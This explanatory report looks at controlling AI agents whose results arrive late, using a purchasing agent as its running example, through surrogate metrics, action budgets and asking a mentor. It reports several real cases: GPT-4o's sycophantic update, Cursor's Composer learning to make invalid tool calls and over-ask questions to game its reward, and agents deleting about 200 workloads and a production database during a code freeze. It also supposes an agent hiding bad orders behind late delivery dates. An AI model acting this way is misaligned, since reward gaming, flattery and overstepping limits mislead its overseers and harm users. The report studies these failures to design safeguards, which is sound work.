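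The surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index failed here because the drugs affected survival by a route that the count of extra beats didn't measure. A doctor who checked only the heart monitor would have thought the drugs were working. The trial revealed the harm because it compared deaths with those in a placebo group.

Reversals also happen online, though the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop consider them rare. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4 percent more posts and was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos and lost 0.5 percent of watch time in the first three weeks, but had gained watch time by the third month. But Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment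 in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The workshop participants also thought published cases exaggerate the problem, because reversals make more interesting papers.

### Optimising against a surrogate

A surrogate can pass every test on old policies and still fail on a new one if engineers chose or trained the new policy to score well on the surrogate. Just picking the top scorer is enough to make its score misleading. Suppose a company tries 100 versions of its agent, and each version's score is its true quality plus a random error that varies just as much. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the top version scores about 3.6 standard deviations of quality above average, but its true quality is only about 1.8 above, so half of its apparent advantage is luck.

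A worse problem arises when the new policy raises the score in a way that no old policy did. One workshop participant described a platform where users who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60 too. If engineers send everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. The workshop's participants generally thought that surrogates work well only within one class of experiment, so an index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team that changes a ranking.

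Suppose engineers train a version of the purchasing agent to get prompt confirmations. In the old records, a slow confirmation usually meant that the supplier was short of stock. The trained version gets every order confirmed promptly by accepting any substitute the supplier offers. The index predicts that 98 percent of its orders will turn out well, but the true share could be 60 percent. Engineers can't learn this from the old records because the old version never accepted substitutes.

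Optimising against a surrogate can also go well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) learned a customer-targeting policy from a surrogate index and later checked it against 18 months of revenue. The index gave almost the same estimate of the effect as the real revenue. A policy learned directly from the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index's policy and one learned from true long-term results had little statistical power. The task also left little room for exploits, since a policy that only decides how to target customers can't invent new ways to raise the index, as an open-world agent can.

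Sigerson and colleagues recommend letting at least some experiments run long enough to measure the real outcome, for example with a long-term holdout. Even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate still works. For the purchasing agent, this means checking the predictions against the 30-day results again for each new version, especially after any training that used the surrogate as its target.

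### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

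Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers.

OpenAI's rollout of the new ChatGPT model started on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began rolling back to the old model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count. The rollback gave them the old model for their next conversation, but it couldn't reverse anything people had already done with the new model's encouragement.

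The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained partly to get good ratings will tend to get them, so this part of the test gave little independent support.

In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Delay seems to explain only part of the failure. Staff recognised the problem within three days of the start of the full release, which is no longer than a short A/B test. OpenAI said its A/B test lacked the right signals, so running it longer with the same metrics might not have helped. The company has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results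 look good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight.

### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gets feedback quickly enough for almost continuous training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

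Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during training. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Failing a task would normally earn a negative reward, but an invalid call removed the example from the data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

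In the second, subtler exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and code it didn't write could not be penalized. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the editing rate would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

An agent could also learn to exploit delayed results. Suppose engineers train the purchasing agent on whatever results are available after 30 days and discard the rest. An order due in 40 days then never counts against the agent, however bad it is. Training could teach the agent to give doubtful orders late delivery dates, just as Composer learned to break its tool calls. A correction like Chapelle's wouldn't prevent this, because the agent itself would be changing the delays.

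Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits more likely but also harder to hide. A simulated benchmark records an exploit as a higher score, whereas real users who want their work done will complain, and their complaints work like bug reports. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice soon. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If somebody discovers a security hole six months later, the reward doesn't reflect it, and the edit that caused it still counts as one that stayed in the code.

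Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower as agents work alone for hours, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. They want each update to learn from data that the current version produced, since older data makes the training less reliable. The purchasing agent could not meet this condition. Its first order would take 30 days to show a result, and Cursor's cycle of one new version every five hours would go through 144 versions in that time.

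### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory appears to offer good news about delay. Its usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward a learner misses by not making the best single choice every time. Joulani and colleagues study a learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options and gets each result late. When each option's results vary randomly around a fixed average, they prove that

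expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is, on average, than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected peak number of unresolved uses of option i. Suppose the agent chooses between two suppliers, one of which costs $5 more per order. If at most 6,000 orders are unresolved at any time, the delay adds no more than $30,000 to the bound, whether the agent runs for one year or ten. That is about 41 cents per order over the 73,000 orders of one year.

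Delay raises the bound on regret more if the results can change arbitrarily over time, for example because suppliers adapt to the agent. Delay then multiplies the bound instead of adding a fixed amount to it. For an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, 6,000 unresolved results multiply the bound by about 77. Joulani and colleagues don't know whether regret actually grows that much when the learner sees only the results of its own choices.

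Both results concern average performance over a long run, so they can hold even if the algorithm makes many bad choices along the way. One of the algorithms handles delay by repeating its current choice until a result for that choice arrives. On a website, this means showing the same ad for a few more minutes, but the purchasing agent could place 6,000 orders with an untested supplier before learning anything about it.

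The guarantee is useful only if losses are bounded and recoverable. Bounded losses keep Δᵢ small enough for the extra term to be tolerable. Standard versions of these algorithms assume that every reward lies within a known range, such as 0 to 1. If one bad order can bankrupt the factory, the range has to include bankruptcy, and a bound of 6,000 bankruptcies would be useless. Averaging over time doesn't help either. A $10 million fraud in the first month averages $1 per order over ten million orders, but the agent would need 137 years to place that many.

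The proof of the fixed penalty assumes recoverability, because it treats each result as an independent draw from the same distribution, whatever the learner did before. But a supplier who has learned the factory's top price will charge more on every later order, so later results come from a worse distribution, and no later choice restores the old one. The proof also assumes that a result's delay is unrelated to its quality, which fails if bad orders end in long disputes.

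The weak point of the guarantee is thus the size of the possible loss, which the company may not know until the results arrive. The company can cap the other factor in the penalty, the number of unresolved actions, from the first day.

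## Limiting how much an agent may do between reviews

The purchasing agent's first results take 30 days, so for the first month the company can't use outcome metrics to decide whether the rollout should proceed. It can still count orders as the agent places them and stop the agent at a fixed number. This is an action budget, a hard limit on how many actions of a given kind an agent may take, or on their total impact, within a set period or before somebody reviews its work. The budget limits the loss while the company waits for results, but it doesn't measure how well the agent performs.

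### What to count

The most familiar budgets limit what an agent costs to run. Providers usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 worth of tokens before anyone noticed. It recommends a warning at 80 percent of the budget, a slowdown at 90 and a halt at 100. This limits spending but not the harm the agent's actions do.

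Limiting the number of actions tracks harm more closely, if the company counts the right thing. One reply from a model can contain several commands, so *R^3-Bench* (2026), a test of how models use a shared budget, counts each command that runs rather than each reply. A limit on the number of orders doesn't restrict their size, and even with a maximum size per order, the total can be large. An agent that places 200 orders a day at $500 each can commit $100,000 daily without exceeding a $500 per-order limit. *RATION* (2026), an access-control scheme for agents, therefore distinguishes between the largest value allowed in one call, the number of calls, and the total value of all calls.

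Accumulated value measures an agent's total impact, and limiting it requires assigning a value to every action. Orders already have a price, but someone has to make up a value for a deleted file or a disclosed secret.

The company can also limit how many actions may be awaiting a result at once. An agent that reaches this limit must wait for a result before acting again, whereas a daily limit resets whether or not results have come in. If the factory falls behind on inspecting deliveries, an agent limited to two orders a day keeps ordering, but one limited to 50 unresolved orders stops when it reaches 50. By contrast, LinkedIn's algorithm recommended more traffic if a week of data was inconclusive.

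Any of these limits needs a rule for actions in progress. Suppose the ordering system crashes just after the agent submits an order, and nobody knows whether the supplier received it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves the most an operation might use before starting it, then records the actual use afterwards. If the operation certainly never started, the system releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used. Under such a rule, the doubtful order would count as placed.

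### 200 workloads in 90 seconds

In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) describes why a team at Anthropic wanted such limits. Malhotra had let an agent clean up unused workloads (programs running on a shared computer cluster) with Malhotra's own access credential, the "token" in the title. One step in the agent's selection came out empty, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every workload. In 90 seconds the agent deleted about 200 of them, belonging to roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs that may have had no saved copy.

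Taking away the agent's permission to delete would have prevented this, but then a person would have to carry out every legitimate deletion. A neighbouring team instead capped deletions at a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace, a section of the cluster. Such a refilling limit works as follows, with ten deletions an hour as an invented figure:

1. The agent sends a deletion request through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real credentials and attaches the agent's identity to the request.
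2. The limiter looks up how much of the allowance for that agent, resource and namespace is left.
3. If at least one deletion is left, the limiter subtracts it and lets the request through.
4. If none is left, it rejects the request and reports the count. The agent can wait or ask a person to run the command.
5. The allowance refills by one deletion every six minutes, up to a maximum of ten.

At the speed of the original accident, the agent would have used up its ten deletions in under five seconds. It could then delete one more every six minutes, for a total of about 90 over an eight-hour night. A refilling limit therefore slows a faulty agent but doesn't stop it, so somebody still has to notice the fault. Malhotra's team also sets alarms on unusual totals. One morning an agent opened far more investigations of failed tests than usual. Each looked reasonable, and only the unusual total made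 it possible to see that dozens had the same cause.

The team decides which actions an agent may take alone by how visible their failures would be. An agent may re-enable a skipped software test, because a wrong decision makes the build fail and a person can easily reverse it. It is not allowed to skip a test, because a wrong decision lets a bug reach users while every check still passes. In the terms used for the purchasing agent, a visible failure has a short outcome delay.

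Visibility isn't enough, since the 200 deletions were easy to see and some of the work was still lost. Malhotra adds an "undo test": if the agent can't restore the previous state itself, or the damage from a mistake would be unacceptable, somebody else must approve the action. The purchasing agent's orders fail both the visibility requirement and the undo test, because a bad order stays hidden for a month and the contract is binding. Applied strictly, these rules would stop the agent from placing any orders on its own. A company that wants it to place some can compromise by limiting unresolved orders.

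Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the accident after a few tens of workloads. The talk gives no count of accidents before and after the cap, so it is evidence that such limits are practical in daily use, but not of how much harm they prevent.

### Sizing the purchasing agent's budget

Suppose a bad order costs the factory $2,000 and the company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 from orders whose results it doesn't yet know. The limit is then

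unresolved orders allowed = tolerated expected loss / (bad-order rate × loss per bad order)

The company doesn't know the bad-order rate, but it can use an upper bound from its record. By the rule of three, 300 clean orders rule out a rate above about 1 percent, so the agent may have 50 unresolved orders at a time ($1,000 / (0.01 × $2,000)). With a 30-day delay, that allows fewer than two orders a day.

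| Clean orders so far | Bad-order rate at most | Unresolved orders allowed | Orders per day | Loss if all of them are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 1.7 | $100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 17 | $1 million |
| 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 6,000 | 200 | $12 million |

The allowance always equals a sixth of the clean record. The orders it permits resolve within 30 days, so if all turn out well, the record grows by a sixth each month. Getting from 300 clean orders to 3,000 takes about 15 months, and reaching full volume takes about two and a half years. One bad order among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate by more than half and cut the allowance from 500 to about 316.

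Slow results also use up capacity. If 1 percent of orders end in a two-year dispute, disputes will eventually occupy about ten of the 50 places, and the agent will slow to about 1.4 orders a day. This slowdown is a reasonable response to an agent that gets into disputes, and it happens automatically.

Limiting the expected loss does not limit how much a single batch can lose. If errors are independent and the rate really is 1 percent, 50 orders contain three or more bad ones only 1.4 percent of the time. But suppose a parts catalogue switches from listing single bolts to boxes of 100, and the agent misreads every entry the same way. All 50 orders are then bad and the factory loses $100,000. If this happens to one batch in 100, the expected loss is still $1,000 per batch, as the company intended.

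If the catalogue never changed while the agent placed the 300 clean orders, they are weak evidence that it will avoid such an error. Agents that share a model can also make errors with a common cause. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that one update by the model's provider could change the behaviour of every agent built on that model at the same time.

The company therefore needs another limit, based on the worst case. If the factory can't afford to lose more than $20,000 at once, the agent may have at most ten unresolved orders, however good its record. The company can also cap the orders with any one supplier. At five per supplier, a dishonest supplier can cost the company at most $10,000, but the cap doesn't help if the agent misreads every supplier's units.

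### A precedent from the stock market

Stockbrokers faced a similar problem when they let clients' computers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Some brokers did not check the orders before they reached the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 and nobody notices for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

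The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set a total credit limit for each client and a capital limit for their own trading. Software must stop any order that would exceed either limit from reaching the exchange. The broker must also block apparent duplicates and individual orders with an implausible size or price. The client may not control these checks, because they limit its own trading.

The SEC insisted that the limits count orders as they enter the market, not just completed trades as some firms wanted, because exposure builds up faster than trades complete. It did allow a discount for strategies in which few orders lead to a trade, as long as the broker keeps checking the model behind the discount. A purchasing agent that sends ten offers and expects one supplier to accept could get a similar discount, but the factory would have ten contracts if all ten suppliers accepted.

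A broker may divide a client's limit among exchanges, so that a $1 million limit over five exchanges becomes $200,000 at each. If the client leaves the limit at one exchange unused, the broker still can't raise the limit at another. This keeps the client's total within $1 million even if the five systems never communicate.

The rule gives no formula for the size of the limit. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), choosing the limit takes business judgement, but the broker must be able to explain the choice and how it meaningfully limits exposure. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that its inspectors have found firms that set limits out of proportion to their business, others that run separate systems without looking at the total, and others that raise a limit for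 a day without making sure it comes down again. The rule was already in force when a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital caused huge losses in 2012.

Limits are easier to enforce on an exchange than in a factory's purchasing department. Every stock order has a price and a standard format, and must pass the broker's checks. A purchasing agent can commit the factory by emailing "agreed, please ship 500", which bypasses the ordering system where the limit is enforced. The company would have to check outgoing messages too, or make clear to suppliers that only orders placed through the ordering system are binding.

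### Earning the right to experiment

Statisticians have studied a budget that grows with success. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a website manager who wants to try new page designs but can't afford to fall more than 10 percent below current revenue at any time. The constraint is

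X₁ + … + X_t ≥ (1 − α) × (D₁ + … + D_t) at every time t

Here X is the reward from the option the learner chose at each step, D is the reward the default option would have earned, and α is the tolerated shortfall, in this case 0.1. The budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never go below zero.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the default earns 0.5 on average. Each use of the default adds 0.05 to the budget (0.5 − 0.45). A trial of something new that earns nothing subtracts 0.45, so nine uses of the default offset one complete failure.

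At each step, Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the option that could plausibly be the best. It then computes the budget using pessimistic assumptions about every option except the default, whose average is known. It tries the option if the budget would stay at or above zero and otherwise uses the default. A simpler method builds up the budget with the default before experimenting, but this multiplies the bound on regret, whereas Wu and colleagues' algorithm only adds to it. They prove that some such addition is unavoidable. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to a baseline policy whose choice can vary from one round to the next, as a company's existing strategy might.

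The method as it stands fails when results arrive late, because it needs each reward before the next choice. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) notes that the algorithm doesn't calibrate its safety check for delay, and proposes an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the delay and restarts a phase when the real delay exceeds it. A cruder fix is to count every unresolved trial as a zero until its result arrives. Fifty unresolved trial orders would then tie up 22.5 units of budget, which take 450 default orders to build up. In effect, this limits the number of unresolved actions, and the limit rises as the company accumulates budget.

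If one trial could lose 1,000 times the maximum reward, the company would need about 20,000 default orders before it could try even once. The proof avoids such cases by assuming average rewards between 0 and 1 and only mild random variation around them. Its main guarantee also concerns average rewards, so an unlucky run can still push the company's actual earnings below the required minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually gets, which is closer to what a company needs because it pays its bills from actual earnings.

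### Charging each action for its risk

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, borrows from insurance. Before an agent acts, a program compares the action with a safe default that the company fixed in advance. For "pay the invoice", for example, the default is "draft the payment for approval". The charge is

toll = risk of the action − risk of its safe default

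Risk here is a measure of possible losses that can give extra weight to the worst ones. The program allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, uses the safe default or asks a person. If there is a 95 percent probability that every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, then with at least that probability the true tolls add up to no more than the starting budget. The arithmetic is trivial, and as Chen says, the whole statistical difficulty is getting estimates that are high enough.

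The scheme closes one obvious loophole. Suppose the toll for ordering E dollars' worth of goods is E²/100,000. One $10,000 order then costs 1,000 units, but ten $1,000 orders cost only ten units each if the program prices them separately, or 100 in total. Chen instead charges each order for the increase it causes in the toll on the running total:

toll = Φ(total after the order) − Φ(total before it)

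where Φ is the pricing function. The ten small orders now cost 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190 units, which adds up to 1,000. The intermediate terms always cancel, so splitting an order saves nothing. This "no-splitting" result holds only within one account. It fails if the agent can open a new session, order through another agent or describe the same goods as a different category, unless the company links those accounts.

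Chen also proves that irreversible authority always carries a positive toll. This follows mostly from the definitions, because an action counts as irreversible only if it might cost more than its safe default and no later step can close the gap. The result about total reserves is more informative. If an agent may already sign contracts that could lose $1 million, and the company now lets it send emails that could lose $100,000, the emails carry a toll but the reserve for the worst single action doesn't rise. Chen doesn't claim that tolls improve an agent's behaviour overall, since an agent that finds one action too expensive may do something worse or refuse to work.

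*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested the scheme on five simulated customer-service cases, including a routine refund and a suspected fraud. "Authority released" is the weighted share of consequential actions the program let through.

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
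| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed limit per action | 75% | $287 |
| No control | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the fixed limit, with about half the loss. This is encouraging, but it is based on five cases and a loss model that Chen wrote, which also counts wrongly refusing a customer as a loss.

### Many agents, one budget

A limit per agent is easy to evade by using more agents. Malhotra warns that if an agent can state its own name, "Sachin" can use up an allowance and return as "Sachin two" with a new one, so the proxy supplies the name and every job the agent starts inherits it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) similarly ties each allowance to the piece of work, so a restart or a new name doesn't create a new allowance.

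Agents can also exceed a risk limit together without any of them evading a check. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a fleet of agents that react to the same event. Each action passed its own check, but together the agents exceeded the company's risk limit by up to 48 times. A shared budget kept every run within the limit as long as the system had counted each action's risk correctly. Mohammadi says that how to count linked risks is still an open problem. The misread catalogue raises the same problem.

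*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that, along any chain of delegation, no agent could damage more resources than the agent that delegated to it. The theorem applies only to a single chain. If one agent starts ten helpers, each within its own limit, the total is safe only if all ten draw on one shared allowance that the system updates before each action.

### What a tight limit costs

With a limit of 50 unresolved orders, the agent handles fewer than two of the factory's 200 daily orders. If each order it handles would save a buyer ten minutes, buyers miss out on about 33 hours of saved work a day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats this tradeoff as the central difficulty of containment, since tighter limits reduce both the damage and the agent's usefulness. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that quotas on agents' computing use lower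 the quality of their output and need careful tuning. People are also tempted to raise a limit "temporarily" when it gets in their way every day, as some stockbrokers did.

There is little evidence on how large the limits should be. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and cloud services. It makes budgets one of the conditions for each level of autonomy, but finds the evidence much less complete for agents that change systems than for agents that only read and diagnose.

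An agent that could judge its own needs might use a tight budget well. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, both since superseded. They recorded each model solving puzzles, searching the web, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse, without enforcing a budget. Then they showed the model its own record up to each step and asked how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible.

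In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On attempts that would fail, they predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and they predicted failure only in the last fifth. In the warehouse, where the budgets covered money, time and storage space, the best model's predicted range contained the true figure about half the time, while the worst models' ranges contained it 17 percent of the time. How well a model performed a task was only weakly related to how well it predicted the resources the task would need.

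Stopping an attempt when the model predicted it was impossible still saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent whose predictions are this optimistic shouldn't control its own limit. It may also reach the limit halfway through a job, so the company has to decide what the agent may still do at that point. *R^3-Bench* blocks further computing when the budget runs out but lets the model record and submit the answers it already has. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to block new orders but still let it cancel existing ones and report its progress.

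### When one action is enough

A limit on the number of actions cannot protect the company from a single permitted action that is catastrophic. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites two recorded incidents. In July 2025, an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging the instruction to leave production alone. In the other incident, an agent trying to clear a project's cache deleted an entire drive. A limit of one deletion a day would have allowed either.

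A budget based on impact does better only if it is smaller than the impact of the action it is meant to prevent. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs in which agents proposed changes to a database, including deleting a table, which counted as about 6,400 units of impact. With a budget of 6,250 units, no run deleted the table and the average loss was $227. Raising the budget by 250 units, to 6,500, let 53 percent of the runs delete the table. The average loss rose to $947, not far below the roughly $1,075 that the agents caused with no control.

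A monthly budget that covers the purchasing agent's ordinary orders may also allow one ruinous contract. For example, a total limit of $25,000 allows 50 orders of $500, but it also allows a single $25,000 order for a part the factory doesn't use. The company can prevent this by limiting each order to $500. Spending limits don't cover disclosures, and the only workable limit on how many the agent makes on its own is zero, which amounts to Waghmare and Sufi's rule that a person must authorise them.

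## Deciding when the agent should wait or ask

If the purchasing agent isn't allowed to disclose anything on its own, it has to ask a person before each disclosure. For most other actions, the company can choose whether the agent acts at once, looks for more information first, or asks. The delay is often justified when a mistake would be permanent, but seldom when somebody could quickly reverse it.

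### What waiting is worth

In 1974, two papers independently explained why a permanent choice calls for more caution than its expected benefit suggests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. The owner can put off building but can't restore the wilderness afterward. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of building and preserving will build too readily, because that comparison leaves out the chance to learn more and choose again. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

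Suppose an order has a 95 percent chance of earning the factory 10 and otherwise loses it 100. The agent can place the order at once, or first pay 2 for a check that reveals whether it would lose money.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act now, loss permanent | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Check first, then act only if the order is good | 0.95 × 10 − 2 | 7.5 |
| Act now, bad order reversible for 5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 | 9.25 |

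When the loss is permanent, the check costs 2 and avoids an expected loss of 5. When somebody can reverse the order for 5, the same check avoids an expected loss of only 0.25, so the agent should skip it. In general, a reliable check is worthwhile if

probability of the bad case × loss after the best available repair > cost of the check

Real checks are less reliable than this one. If a reviewer spots only 80 percent of bad orders, the value of checking falls from 7.5 to 6.5, and a reviewer who spots fewer than 40 percent isn't worth using. Delay also reduces the value of checking. If the supplier withdraws the offer 25 percent of the time while the agent waits for an answer, checking is worth about 5.1. If the supplier withdraws it more than about 32 percent of the time, checking is worse than acting at once.

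The 9.25 in the last row depends on someone noticing the bad order in time to reverse it. If a supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours and the factory discovers bad orders after 30 days, the right to cancel is almost useless. An action that Waghmare and Sufi would call compensable then needs the same caution as an irreversible one.

Waiting is useful only if it brings new information. Arrow and Fisher's landowner learns more as the years pass, but a purchasing agent that holds an order until tomorrow will usually have no more information than it has today. To learn more, it has to look something up or ask someone who knows.

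### Heaven or Hell

An agent that can't ask has to learn by trying things. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell beforehand which is which. Trying an action would reveal this, but by then the agent can't go back.

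Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. An agent that guesses goes to Hell half the time, so on average it collects about 500 less than one that knew the answer over 1,000 steps, and about 5,000 less over 10,000. More experience doesn't help, because everything the agent learns after its first choice comes too late to change that choice.

To measure such a loss, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor, a supervisor whom it can ask for help:

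regret = mentor's expected total reward − agent's expected total reward

The agent and the mentor start in the same state, but each then follows its own path. Some earlier research instead compares the two only in the situations the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, performs perfectly from then on. A purchasing agent that told a supplier the factory's top price in January would likewise look faultless for the rest of the year if it got the best prices still available. With separate paths, its regret keeps growing, because the mentor never revealed the price and still pays less.

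Researchers have avoided the problem in three ways. Most assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, as a news site can. Some give the agent enough knowledge in advance, such as a policy that is certain to be safe. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask for help. In Heaven or Hell, one question to someone who knows the answer is enough.

### How often the agent has to ask

A purchasing agent faces many choices, and a mentor who had to answer a question about each one might as well do the job. In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues investigated whether an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. At each step t, the payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

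chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

over all T choices. If each order has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through 200 orders is 82 percent, and the chance of getting through a month's 6,000 is about 0.25 percent. For a 95 percent chance of surviving the month, the risk per order must be below about 1 in 117,000.

Regret is now the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The company wants the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, so it isn't enough for average regret per choice to shrink.

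Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of choices on which the agent asks its mentor falls towards zero as the number of choices grows, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 100 percent, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others.

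Suppose an agent makes a million choices across 10,000 such sections and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there, and about half the time it wrongly takes the risky action. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But with about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

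The second result is more hopeful. If the agent can learn the mentor's policy from examples and can transfer answers between similar situations, both the regret and the share of questions can fall towards zero. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of rules that might describe how the mentor decides, each with a weight.
2. On a small random share of choices, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that gave a different answer.
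3. On other choices, it draws a rule according to the weights and looks up the action that the rule recommends.
4. It then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor told it to take that action. If the two are close enough, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

The random questions make wrong actions rare, and the similarity test makes the remaining wrong actions nearly safe, because the mentor approved the same action in almost the same situation.

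The theorem treats a class of rules the mentor might follow as learnable if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can't avoid in the worst case. For example, suppose the mentor follows one of 1,000 known rules and the agent sees the right answer after every choice. If the agent always follows the majority of the remaining rules and discards those that were wrong, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. Infinite classes of rules can also have a finite Littlestone dimension. If situations arise with enough randomness, it is sufficient for a weaker measure, the VC dimension, to be finite. In the discouraging example, the mentor could follow any combination of answers across the sections, so no such limit holds as the number of sections grows.

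In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the second result from survival to reward, proving that an agent using this approach also earns nearly as much per step as the mentor in the long run. The guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that meets the assumptions, so they can choose one that measures how far the agent drifts from the mentor's course. An agent that rarely drifts stays in situations similar to the mentor's and earns similar rewards. But it might not do better than the mentor. If the factory's buyers tend to trust a dishonest supplier, an agent with very low regret may trust that supplier too.

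These guarantees don't depend on how late outcomes arrive, because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from results. They hold whether the factory discovers a bad order after an hour or after 30 days, but they require the mentor to already know the right answer.

### Whether a real agent meets the conditions

The theorems rest on a long list of assumptions, and a purchasing agent built on a language model meets few of them.

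| Assumption | Does the purchasing agent meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| A mentor answers every question before the agent acts | Partly. Buyers can answer during working hours |
| The mentor follows one fixed rule that depends only on the current situation | No. Buyers disagree, get tired and change their minds |
| The mentor is almost always safe (the proof works without this, but its guarantee is then worth little) | Unknown for most companies |
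| The agent knows a learnable class of rules that includes the mentor's | Nobody has shown this for a buyer's judgement |
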